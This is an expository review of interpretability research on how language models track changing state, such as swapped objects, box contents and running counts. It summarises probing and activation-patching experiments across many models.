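As Mozer and colleagues point out, a transformer can often reread its context instead of tracking state. If x = 4 is the only assignment to x, the model can look it up when asked for x. If x = 2 comes later, the model can still look up the value, as long as it finds the latest assignment. This doesn't work for swaps, because the line that originally assigned x's current value may not mention x.

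Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. Merrill and colleagues describe a problem that needs both, in which a program swaps several variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. Recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can find the entry. When they trained small models on this problem, hybrids remained accurate on long inputs, while transformers and purely recurrent models got worse. But the version of Olmo 3 that scored at chance on swaps in StateBench is also a hybrid, and its recurrent layers allow the larger range of β. Evidently, a model whose architecture can represent the solution may still not learn to use it in training.

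Unlike a transformer, a purely recurrent model must condense whatever it will later use from the text into fixed-size states. Copying the states of all its layers into another run would therefore transfer everything the model still had available from the past. A transformer can leave this information spread across many positions and collect it only when needed.

### The last position holds a result

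Under the associative algorithm, the state is condensed in the sense that the last position ends up with all of it. In the example, position 4 holds the product of all four rearrangements after layer 2, which is enough to give the order A C B. Li, Guo and Andreas found that in the late layers, restoring earlier positions no longer affects the answer, so by then the answer must depend on the last position alone.

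However, the activation contains only the result of the tracking, not a method for doing it. If a researcher copied it into a run on four different rearrangements, we should expect the model to answer A C B again. The activation from after layer 1 contains only a_3 a_4, or "swap the left and right objects". If the researcher copied that activation instead, the model should apply the swap to whatever order the new sequence had reached after two steps. If the first two rearrangements in the new sequence cancel out, the answer should be C B A, which may be wrong for both the original sequence and the new one.

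Li, Guo and Andreas did not run this test. They left the last position out of some of their patching experiments because changing it almost always destroys the prediction. In another experiment, they deleted the activation at one position at a time. In early layers, nearly every position mattered. In later layers, the important positions were more widely spaced, and in the last layers no single position before the last one mattered. This fits the view that the products needed for the answer start out spread across the sequence and gradually reach the last position.

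The next update does not require the condensed state. If a fifth rearrangement follows, position 5 first combines a_4 and a_5, then adds a_2 a_3 from position 3, and finally a_1 from position 1. It never reads the finished state at position 4. A probe would find the correct state at both positions, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had updated one to get the other.

These models also learned the rule during training, so it is in their weights and available at every position. But a vector for counting fruit has to supply the rule at the last colon, and the model still has to compute the partial results for the new list.

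## How pretrained models track objects that move

The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations had to give the objects' order after every update. In an ordinary story, several objects may move before a reader is asked about one of them, and the others may never come up. A pretrained language model could keep an up-to-date description of the scene as it reads, or it could work out the answer from the text only when asked. Both methods can give the right answer, so researchers have to study the model's activations to find out which one it uses.

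### The box task

Much of the recent evidence comes from the box task, which Kim and Schuster designed in 2023. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues use a version of it. One of their examples describes seven boxes and then changes the contents of three.

| Text so far | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
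| "Put the watch into Box 1" | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2" | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

Boxes 3 to 6 contain a television, a brain, a book and a pin throughout. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. A model that just looked up Box 1 in the opening description would name only the peach.

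Tang and colleagues mainly studied CodeLlama 13B, with further tests on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B. All three models are now several generations old, and CodeLlama does the task poorly. For non-empty boxes, it named exactly the right objects in 13% of cases after one operation on the box and 29% after two. Llama 3.1 70B reached 91% and 74% with two solved examples in the prompt, but it did much worse without examples, which is how most of the experiments were run. The first object a model names is right more often than the full list. CodeLlama's first object was right in about 91% of cases after a single PUT (an operation that adds an object) and 84% after a single REMOVE.

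### Probing for the whole scene

To look for a full description of the scene, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the final "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicts which of the seven boxes contains it, or that none does. A local probe predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the question. They scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the text, because most of the 100 are absent from any given text.

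In CodeLlama, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. A third set of probes detected whether the text mentioned an object. The last token therefore contains information about objects in other boxes, but the probes could not recover which box each one was in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

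The local result is weaker than an accuracy of 0.9 makes it look. In the example, three of the nine objects mentioned in the text are in Box 1, so a probe that always answered "no" would be correct for six of them. It would do even better on the many boxes that contain only one object. Recall and precision avoid this problem. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of objects it reports that are in the box. The table gives all three measures for local probes on CodeLlama at different positions.

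| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in a sentence that changes the box | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the first and last rows, but precision is more than four times as high at the final "the". So the contents of the queried box are much easier to read after the question than at the earlier sentences about that box. Even at the final "the", the probes miss over a third of the objects.

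The first row is less informative than it seems, because Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer at those positions. Later positions cannot attend to the last layer's output, so a description the model keeps for later use would more likely be in a middle layer. Their other probes partly cover this gap. In early layers, they found information about whether an object had been removed, but only within the sentence describing the removal, and it did not accumulate across sentences.

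### Probing for earlier states

A model could also wait for the question and then apply the operations in successive layers. For Box 1 in the example, the last position would represent the peach alone in an early layer, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for these earlier contents, using texts for which the model had answered correctly. If the updates happened in order, the probes for earlier contents should peak in earlier layers. But in both CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 70B, they peaked around the same layers as the probe for the final contents.

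Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant information in parallel at the last token. This result is evidence against step-by-step updating, but weaker evidence against the associative algorithm, which combines updates with each other before applying them. A model using that algorithm would not pass through the earlier contents at the last position either. To rule out the associative algorithm, researchers would have to look for combined updates, such as "add a watch and an apple", as well as earlier states.

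### Binding identifiers and lookback

A model that collects information after the question needs some way to find the right objects. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this in scenes where nothing changes. In one of their tasks, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. Because the text contains both names and both countries, the model must match Bob with the right country.

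They found that the model marks each name and its country with a matching label, which they call a binding identifier. If e is the name, a is the country and k is the number of the pair, the activations at the two words are approximately

name: f_E(e) + b_E(k), country: f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent the words, and the b terms represent the label. When a question names Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label.

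To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels of the first and second pair by averaging over many texts. They then used this difference to swap the labels on the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03, because the model now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the labels on the names alone had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Random changes of the same kind hardly affected accuracy.

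Matching labels at two positions therefore pair Bob with Thailand. The model can detect this match with attention when it needs to, so the pairing does not have to be stored at any one position. Models also use other methods. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model stored the connection more directly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports, from nine models and ten tasks, that finding a pair by its place in the text works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on two other mechanisms.

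Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how models retrieve tracked information. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The model first makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "the first drink". One copy, the address, stays at the drink's position, next to the information that may be needed later, which they call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, moves to the last position once the question has appeared. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the last position. They call this a lookback, and suggest that models learn it because the question comes after the story, so labeling information that might be useful lets the model retrieve it when the question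 requires it.

Their patching experiment on Llama 3 70B shows the pointer and the payload separately. In the first story, beer comes first and coffee, the correct answer, comes second. The second story uses other drinks and reverses the order of the characters, so its answer, tea, comes first. The researchers copied the activation at the final colon from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers, the activation contained a pointer to the first drink, which in the first story is beer.

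### Adding an object

The same kind of retrieval seems to handle objects that a story adds later. Tang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in CodeLlama to find those that matter for naming an object, once for objects in the opening description and once for objects that PUT adds. In both cases the heads form a chain of four groups:

1. In early layers, heads at an earlier mention of the box number collect the object's place in the text.
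2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question attend to that earlier mention and copy this information.
3. Heads at the last token read it from the box number in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the last token attend to the object itself and make the model more likely to name it.

The two chains share many heads in the last two groups but few in the first two. The heads in the first group were still largely interchangeable when the researchers swapped them between the chains. Both chains also use the same directions in the residual stream to carry an object's position in the text. An added object therefore gets its own link to the box, much like an object in the opening description.

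CodeLlama's mistakes fit this account. When Box 1 contains a peach from the description and a watch from a PUT sentence, the model often names only the objects from one source. It named the complete contents only 19% of the time, although 91% of the objects it named were correct. A model reading from a finished list for Box 1 would be less likely to omit just the objects from one sentence.

### Removing an object

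REMOVE is harder to implement this way because the object and its original link to the box remain in the text, and the model must avoid retrieving them. To see how models do this, Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama gives to possible answers with and without a removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score much less, so other objects ended up with higher scores. This also happened, less strongly, when the sentence removed the object from a different box than the one in the question. Most of the other models they tested showed the same pattern.

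Probes could detect an object's removal both at the word for the object and at the box number in the removal sentence. To find out which the model uses, the researchers erased the directions the probes relied on. Doing this at the object made the model name it again, but doing it at the box number had no effect, even though the probes were more accurate there. The model therefore seems to attach a suppression tag to the object itself, meaning roughly "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is no longer in Box 2".

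The original box task cannot reveal this shortcut because each object appears in only one box, so an object that leaves its box without going to another has left the scene. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

- The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3.
- Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
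- The text removes a peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answer, and how often erasing the tag at the most effective layer repaired these errors.

| Prompt | CodeLlama 13B: errors | CodeLlama 13B: repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: errors | Llama 3.1 70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
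| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object returns | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The prompts with two pills are the clearest test because they leave no doubt about which box the writer meant. In the other prompts, a reader might take the removal from the wrong box as a slip and assume that the writer meant Box 3. A repair works in about three quarters of these errors, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of them, even allowing for the choice of the best layer.

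This explanation does not fully account for an object that returns. Llama 3.1 70B made this error in only about three of 300 cases, so it must have some way to let a later PUT override an earlier tag. With so few errors, its repair rate means little. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag repaired only 24% of the errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also work out which operation came last, and that erasing a tag does not help with this. They could not find all the heads that carry out REMOVE.

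### Swapping two boxes

The clearest test of whether a model updates its description of a scene uses an operation that does not name the objects. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Each text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. If the model updates its description at the swap, it should link R to the sock before the question comes. It could instead keep the original links, remember that the contents of R and S were swapped, and apply the swap when it retrieves the answer.

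In terms of binding identifiers, the rabbit and R have label 0, the sock and S have label 1, and the toy and T have label 2. A swap of boxes i and j defines a rule for changing labels:

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for any other box.

Under the second hypothesis, objects keep their original labels. To answer a question about R, the model starts with label 0, changes it to ρ(0) = 1 and retrieves the object with label 1, the sock.

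Patching in Gemma 2 9B supported the second hypothesis. In the later layers, the sock's identity went directly from its first mention to the last position, without passing through the boxes in the swap sentence. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and then the question. If the model had built a new description of the scene at the swap, the researchers would expect the sock's identity to pass through the updated representation of its box.

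Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap sentence and then asked about each box in turn. This shifted the answers only for the box that the original question was about. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all the boxes. A stronger effect is expected at the colon because the model produces its answer there, but the limited effect at the full stop suggests that it holds information about the swap rather than a complete new scene. The experiment cannot rule out a new scene spread over several positions.

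The researchers then looked for a small set of attention heads that could do the whole task. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a set of 38 heads out of 672. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model chose the correct object out of three with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads gave 0.34, about the same as guessing. The corresponding sets in three other models contained 4 to 11% of the heads and reached accuracies between 0.71 and 0.91. The lowest of these matches the accuracy of the full Llama 3.2 3B.

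One group of these heads appears to hold the pointer. To test this, Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention pattern at the final colon, from a text whose answer was the first object into the original text, whose answer was the sock. This raised the score (logit) of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control, they copied the attention pattern from a text with the same structure but different objects, and the score of that text's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore determine where the model reads the answer from and contribute little to which word it reads there.

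Models differ in how the pointer finds its target. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the lookup label at the final colon moved attention to the other object, and changing the objects' labels to match cancelled most of the effect, as expected if the heads compare labels. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the two Llama models, changing the lookup label had little effect, and the two changes together did not cancel out. The evidence that models defer the swap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they all do so in the same way.

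Most of these texts contain a single swap. Tests with more boxes and an extra swap that did not affect the answer gave similar results, but they do not require the model to combine swaps. If R trades with S and S then trades with T, the model has to apply two label changes in the right order. If it defers them until the question, it still has to solve the same problem as permutation composition, with fewer layers left.

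When models write out their reasoning, they also tend to collect the updates for each entity separately and then work them out in a different order from the text, according to *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025). This is possible if each entity moves by a number of steps, but in a swap, each entity's new position depends on where the other one was. Models that struggle with the task lose track of the state more often with swaps.

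### Evidence for a maintained state

An earlier paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), had reached a different conclusion, that BART and T5 represent how the entities in a text change. In one of its datasets, instructions pour, mix and drain coloured liquids in several beakers. A linear probe on T5 recovered the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed. The probe got every beaker right in 14.3% of texts, compared with none for that guess.

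They also showed that the models use this information. In a text where the first beaker had been emptied, they replaced the activations at the description of the second beaker with activations from a text where the second beaker was empty. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty in 75% of cases, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

This is consistent with the box results, because BART and T5 process text differently. Their encoders, which Li, Nye and Andreas probed, let every position attend to both earlier and later text. The representation of a beaker's description at the start can therefore reflect an instruction to empty it several sentences later, which is impossible in a causal model. The researchers had also trained most of the models further on these kinds of text. Even in these encoders, no single position contained the whole scene.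 Probes for a beaker's state worked at that beaker's description but barely beat the baseline at the descriptions of other beakers.

The best evidence for a complete scene at one token position comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists give only the square of each new disc, so the model has to work out which discs have changed colour. A non-linear probe could read the whole board from the activations with high accuracy. Altering the activations to match a different board changed the predicted moves accordingly.

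According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the prevailing view is that OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of model on the game, including LLaMA 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and argues that they too learn the board. Pretrained models may also hold some state before they reach the question. When Dai and Fan replaced one model's activations at the last operation before the question, some of the object locations in its answers changed.

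### Why some models keep the state and others do not

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from those trained on permutations because the box texts name the objects. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names both the object and its new location, so a model can often find the answer by attending to a few relevant sentences. In permutation composition, an update such as "swap the left and middle objects" does not name the objects that move. In Othello, a move can change the colour of a disc without naming its square.

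This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The swap sentence in Oh and Demberg's texts does not name the rabbit or the sock either, yet the models still seem to work out the answer only when they reach the question. The opening description does name them, which may be enough when there is only one swap to undo.

A second explanation is the difference in training. The Othello model has to predict a legal move after every move, and which moves are legal can depend on any part of the board. Like the permutation models, it is in effect tested on the whole state at every position. A pretrained model mostly has to predict the next word of a text, which seldom depends on the contents of all seven boxes. One could separate the two explanations by training a model on box texts that name every object but require it to predict the contents of all the boxes after each sentence. If this model kept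 an up-to-date scene, naming the objects would not be what prevents other models from keeping one.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The Othello experiments also show why the global probes' low accuracy is not conclusive. In the first experiments, linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then labelled the same squares by whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, and linear probes became highly accurate by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such probes succeed even on a one-layer model.

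The failure has a simple mathematical reason. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and -1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 on odd moves, when black plays, and -1 on even moves. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and -1 for white, is then

c = m × p.

Suppose the activation contains m and p separately. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them plus a constant, αm + βp + γ. For a black disc this sum must be positive both when m = p = 1 and when m = p = -1, so their average, γ, is positive. For a white disc the sum must be negative both when m = 1 and p = -1 and when m = -1 and p = 1, so γ is negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. The model's activations therefore contained all the information about the colours, but in a form that the first linear probes could not use.

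The box probes could fail for a similar reason, because the model stores the locations only as matching labels at different positions, or because the probes had too little training data. Tang and colleagues trained their global probes on about 5,000 sentences, in which a given object would be in a given box fewer than a hundred times on average, while the linear probes for the Othello board had 3.5 million games. The local probes had the same 5,000 sentences, but they only had to learn a yes-or-no answer for each object.

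The interventions are better evidence that the models do not rely on an up-to-date description of the scene. Removing a pill from one box makes CodeLlama omit a pill in another, which would not happen if it read its answer from a current list of contents. Gemma retrieves the sock from the sentence that originally placed it in Box S, and it should not need that sentence if it had updated the scene at the swap. The activations might still contain an unused description of the current scene, but these models' answers do not seem to depend on it.

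### What the final position can carry

In the pretrained models, then, the final position contains only the part of the state that the question asks about, and only once the model has read the question. Copying this activation into the same story with a question about a different box would not supply that box's contents or restore the whole scene. Prakash and colleagues' results suggest that a late-layer activation would carry over the old answer, while one from an earlier layer would carry a pointer that the model would follow to an object in the new text.

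This way of finding an answer may suit an inserted task vector, because a model that already does most of the work after the question loses little when the rule also arrives at the end. The fruit-position task, which did transfer in Gemma, may work by the same kind of retrieval. None of Li, Campbell and colleagues' fourteen tasks involves a moving object, so we don't know whether a vector could also restore that kind of tracking.

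When a model counts fruit, it has no comparable payload to retrieve. In "lime, pear, bunny", no position holds "two" unless the model has already started counting there.

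## Where a model holds a running count

A model that is told what to count before it reads a list can start counting at the first item, and some models seem to do this. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, how many items were in lists of one to nine fruits. The researchers conclude that these models have an internal counter that goes up with each item.

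### A counter at the items

To test this, they copied the activations of k items from one list (the source) into another (the target). If the copied activations contain a count and the model continues from it, the answer should be

N_source + N_target - k.

Suppose the source has five items and the target has six, and we copy the source's last three items over the target's first three. The third position in the target then holds a count of five, and the three remaining items should bring it to eight. The table shows the average probability of the predicted answer when the question comes before the list.

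| Copied activations | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Two items and their separators | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Three items and their separators | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Separators of three items only | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Three items without separators | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A single item had almost no effect, but two or three with their separators usually changed the answer as predicted. The commas carried more of the count than the fruit names in Llama 3, but less in Qwen 2.5. A comma is a sensible place to update a count because a name can span several tokens and the comma marks its end.

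Accuracy also depends on the separators. On comma-separated lists that repeat a single fruit, Qwen 2.5 was right 92% of the time and Llama 3 94%. Replacing some of the commas with random separators reduced accuracy to 8% and 11%. With no separators, Qwen 2.5 got every list right, but Llama 3 got only a quarter of them right.

Hasani and colleagues also propose that a model reports the highest count it holds at any position. If so, the answer after copying k items should be the larger of N_source and N_target - k. With three copied items, this answer had an average probability of 0.80 in Llama 3 and 0.95 in Qwen 2.5. However, the larger number is usually N_source. If all the combinations in their table of predictions are equally common, a model that always reported N_source would score 0.84. The result is therefore some evidence for the proposal in Qwen 2.5 but none in Llama 3.

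The models count about as well when the question comes after the list as when it comes before. When asked how many apples were in a mixed list with some fruits repeated, Llama 3 was right 94% of the time with the question last and 90% with it first. Qwen 2.5 was right 88% of the time in both orders. But copying three items and their separators had less effect with the question last. In that order, the predicted answer had a probability of only 0.12 in Llama 3 and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5.

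These two figures overstate the difference. Even with nothing copied, the models seem to have given the correct answer a probability of only 0.47 and 0.40 in this order, compared with 0.88 and 1.00 with the question first. The copied count still mattered less after allowing for this lower baseline, most clearly in Llama 3. A running count at the items therefore seems to matter more when the counting question comes before them.

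### Changing the count at the end of the list

Much longer lists give similar results. Dai and Fan gave the six models lists of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and had them answer at once, without written reasoning. They trained linear probes on the final position at four depths and tested them on counts left out of the training data.

The probes could recover the count at every depth. On lists short enough for the model to count reliably, the best probe's rounded prediction equalled the count in 69 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

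Dai and Fan then changed the activation at the final position so that the probe would read a different count. The models' answers stayed the same at almost every layer, even though the changes were substantial. In the last layer of one model, a change of twenty counts moved the activation by 57% of the distance between real activations for those counts. The only exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme changes in late layers occasionally switched the answer to one particular number, regardless of the target count.

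Copying the whole last-layer activation from another prompt transfers that prompt's answer, even when the researchers leave the value along the probe's direction unchanged. Copying only the value along that direction never transfers the answer. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the direction accounts for only 3 to 9% of the difference between two such activations.

To find what does carry the answer, Dai and Fan looked at the part of the activation that directly sets the scores of the number tokens. In five of the six models, replacing only this part transferred the answer in every trial that could show it. Removing it destroyed most answers in all six. Some effect was guaranteed because this part sets the scores. However, the same part also carries the answer, at a similar depth, when a model copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a short list. So by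 the last layers, the final position holds a number ready to output, in a form that is not specific to counting.

### Changing the count at every item

The count at the item positions affects the answer in some models. Dai and Fan raised or lowered it by up to eight at every item from a chosen point in the list onwards. As separate controls, they made a change of the same size in a random direction and changed only the final position. The table shows how far the answer moved for each item added to the count, at the layer where each model responded most.

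| Model | Layer | Count shifted at the items | Random direction | Final position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | -0.07 | -0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | -0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | -0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

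A value of 0.5 means that raising the count by four raises the answer by two. The first three models therefore use the count at the item positions, but their answers always change by less than the count does. Gemma 4 also responded to random changes, in the opposite direction, which makes its value of 0.52 harder to interpret.

Shifting the count changed the answer only in the middle layers. At the earliest layer tested, it had no effect in any model, presumably because later layers recomputed the count from the items. Once the answer had formed at the final position, shifting the count at the items no longer changed it.

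The other three models may use the count at layers between the four that the researchers tested, or they may get it in another way. Probes read the count at the items equally well in all six models, so we cannot infer from a successful probe there whether a model will respond to a change at the items.

### Continuing from a borrowed count

A running count should also determine how the model counts later items. Dai and Fan tested this by copying the count from one list into another. Suppose they overwrite the activations of the last eight items in a 30-item list with those from a 20-item list, then add five new items. The model should answer 25 if it continues from the copied count, and 35 if it recounts the text, which still contains all 35 items.

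The number of items to copy and the layers to copy them from were chosen on one set of lists, and the method was then tested on new ones. In gpt-oss-20b, copying eight items from layer 8 upwards gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases and was off by at most one in 12. Gemma 4 26B needed twelve items and gave the predicted answer in 9 of 20 cases. In gpt-oss-120b, copying from layer 5 upwards worked in 7 of 18 cases.

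The controls make it unlikely that the edit just disturbed the models. When the researchers wrote a list's own activations back into it, or wrote in activations from another list with the same count, the answers did not change. When they used activations from an earlier point in the other list, the models mostly continued from the count at that point.

In gpt-oss-20b, copying one, two or four items had no effect. Dai and Fan conclude that the model recomputes the count from the last several items instead of inheriting it from a single activation at the end of the list. No single position is enough to restore the running count, so it is not condensed in the sense defined at the start. Hasani and colleagues found the same on much shorter lists, where copying one item did almost nothing and copying three with their separators was nearly always enough to restore the count.

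The copying also has to start in an early layer for the model to take on the other list's count. In gpt-oss-20b, it no longer had any effect when it started at layer 9 and covered only layers 9 to 23. By layer 9, the information that later items needed from earlier ones had apparently already reached them.

### The same edit on moving objects

Dai and Fan also applied this method to objects that swap places. They gave Gemma 4 26B a text that assigned starting locations to three to five objects, described two swaps and asked where one object was. They then replaced the activations at the sentence about the second swap with those from another text, which had a different first swap but the same second swap. Because this sentence was identical in both texts, the copied activations could differ from the originals only in what they carried over from earlier.

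In some of the second texts, the first swap involved a different pair of locations, and in others it had no effect. The table shows how often the model placed an object where it would be in the second text. In the sham edit, the researchers wrote the first text's own activations back.

| Objects | First swap in the second text | Edit | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | different pair | 56% | 16% |
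| 3 | no effect | 59% | 33% |
| 4 | different pair | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | no effect | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | different pair | 28% | 13% |
| 5 | no effect | 44% | 32% |

The sham edit matters because the model makes mistakes on its own. In the rows where the first swap has no effect, the answer that counts as a success is also the one the model would give if it forgot the first swap. The success rate was 40 percentage points higher with the real edit than with the sham edit in the first row, but only 8 points higher in the fourth.

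The edit seemed to change the locations without changing the model's record of the text. The model always answered correctly when asked which locations the first swap had named, and objects with the same location in both texts nearly always stayed where they were. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the second swap differed between the texts, the edit moved every object as intended, but the model then also reported the wrong swap.

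So in one model, a sentence about the second swap carries some information about the result of the first. This is evidence for a maintained state in a pretrained model, although Oh and Demberg's results for Gemma 2 9B suggest that models apply a single swap only when asked. Both findings could hold if a model begins to combine swaps when it reads a second one. The copied sentence covered twelve or thirteen tokens, so here too the state did not come from a single position.

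### Readable counts behind wrong answers

Several studies have found that a probe can recover the correct count when the model gives the wrong one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested how well seven models count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 words. The models failed in different ways on the same lists. Qwen 2.5 32B always counted ten common words correctly, but it was right only 5% of the time on eleven, usually answering twelve. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always undercounted when it was wrong, and OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few mid-sized numbers.

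The researchers trained linear probes on the last layer at the answer position, with one set predicting the true count and another predicting the number the model gave. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe for the true count, on wrong answers | Probe for the model's answer, on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
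| OLMo 2 32B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

In all seven models, probes for the true count were correct on 85 to 96% of the lists that the model got wrong. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 7%. In every model, the true count was easier to read from the activation than the wrong answer the model was about to give.

If the late layers spoil a correct count, changing them should help. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by -0.5, which reversed its effect and halved its size. This repaired 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version. It repaired only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which also tends to answer odd-length lists with a nearby even number. Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers overall but broke 182 others.

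Another edit pushed the activation towards the average for the right count. It repaired up to 28% of these errors in Gemma, but it also cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists that Gemma had counted correctly. These results make it unlikely that the model has already computed the correct count and one faulty component is blocking it from the output.

### A late MLP and a repeated word

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced counting errors to particular MLPs. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, linear probes predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards.

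Venkatesh also translated each layer's activation into words. In the three failing models, the wrong number moved ahead of the correct one and stayed ahead after an MLP at 85 to 93% of the model's depth. In the 1B Llama, this was the MLP in layer 14 of 16. Venkatesh interprets this as the MLP overwriting a correctly encoded count.

That description is too strong for the 1B model, where the MLP usually had no correct leading answer to overwrite. The leading number before this MLP was 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Removing the MLP's output didn't correct the answer for ten words either. The model still output 8, and for lists of 12 and 15 words its answer changed from 8 to 16.

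The 3B model is a better example. Its MLP in layer 26 was pushing the answer to 14 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve words. Venkatesh replaced that MLP's output with an average from lists of different words, and the model then answered 9 for nine words, 11 for ten, 11 for eleven and 13 for twelve. Since the replacement was the same for each list, information about the length must have come from elsewhere in the network, and it was close to the right count but often off by one.

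Separating the words with commas, new lines or vertical bars also fixed the 3B model's answer, and the same MLP then favoured the correct number. No separator helped the 1B model. Each condition used one prompt, so a different wording could change the details, and some of Venkatesh's rewordings did fix the answer.

### Letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about counting letters, such as the i's in "distribution". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts whose answers were split evenly between one, two and three. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% they would get by guessing. Gemma and Qwen mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

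Datta and colleagues looked for the count by training linear probes on tokens, on whole words and on the end of the prompt, then testing them on words not in the training data. They report that early and middle layers already contain the information about letters. They also patched activations between prompts with different words or letters to find components that lower the correct answer's score. These were mainly the MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last layer.

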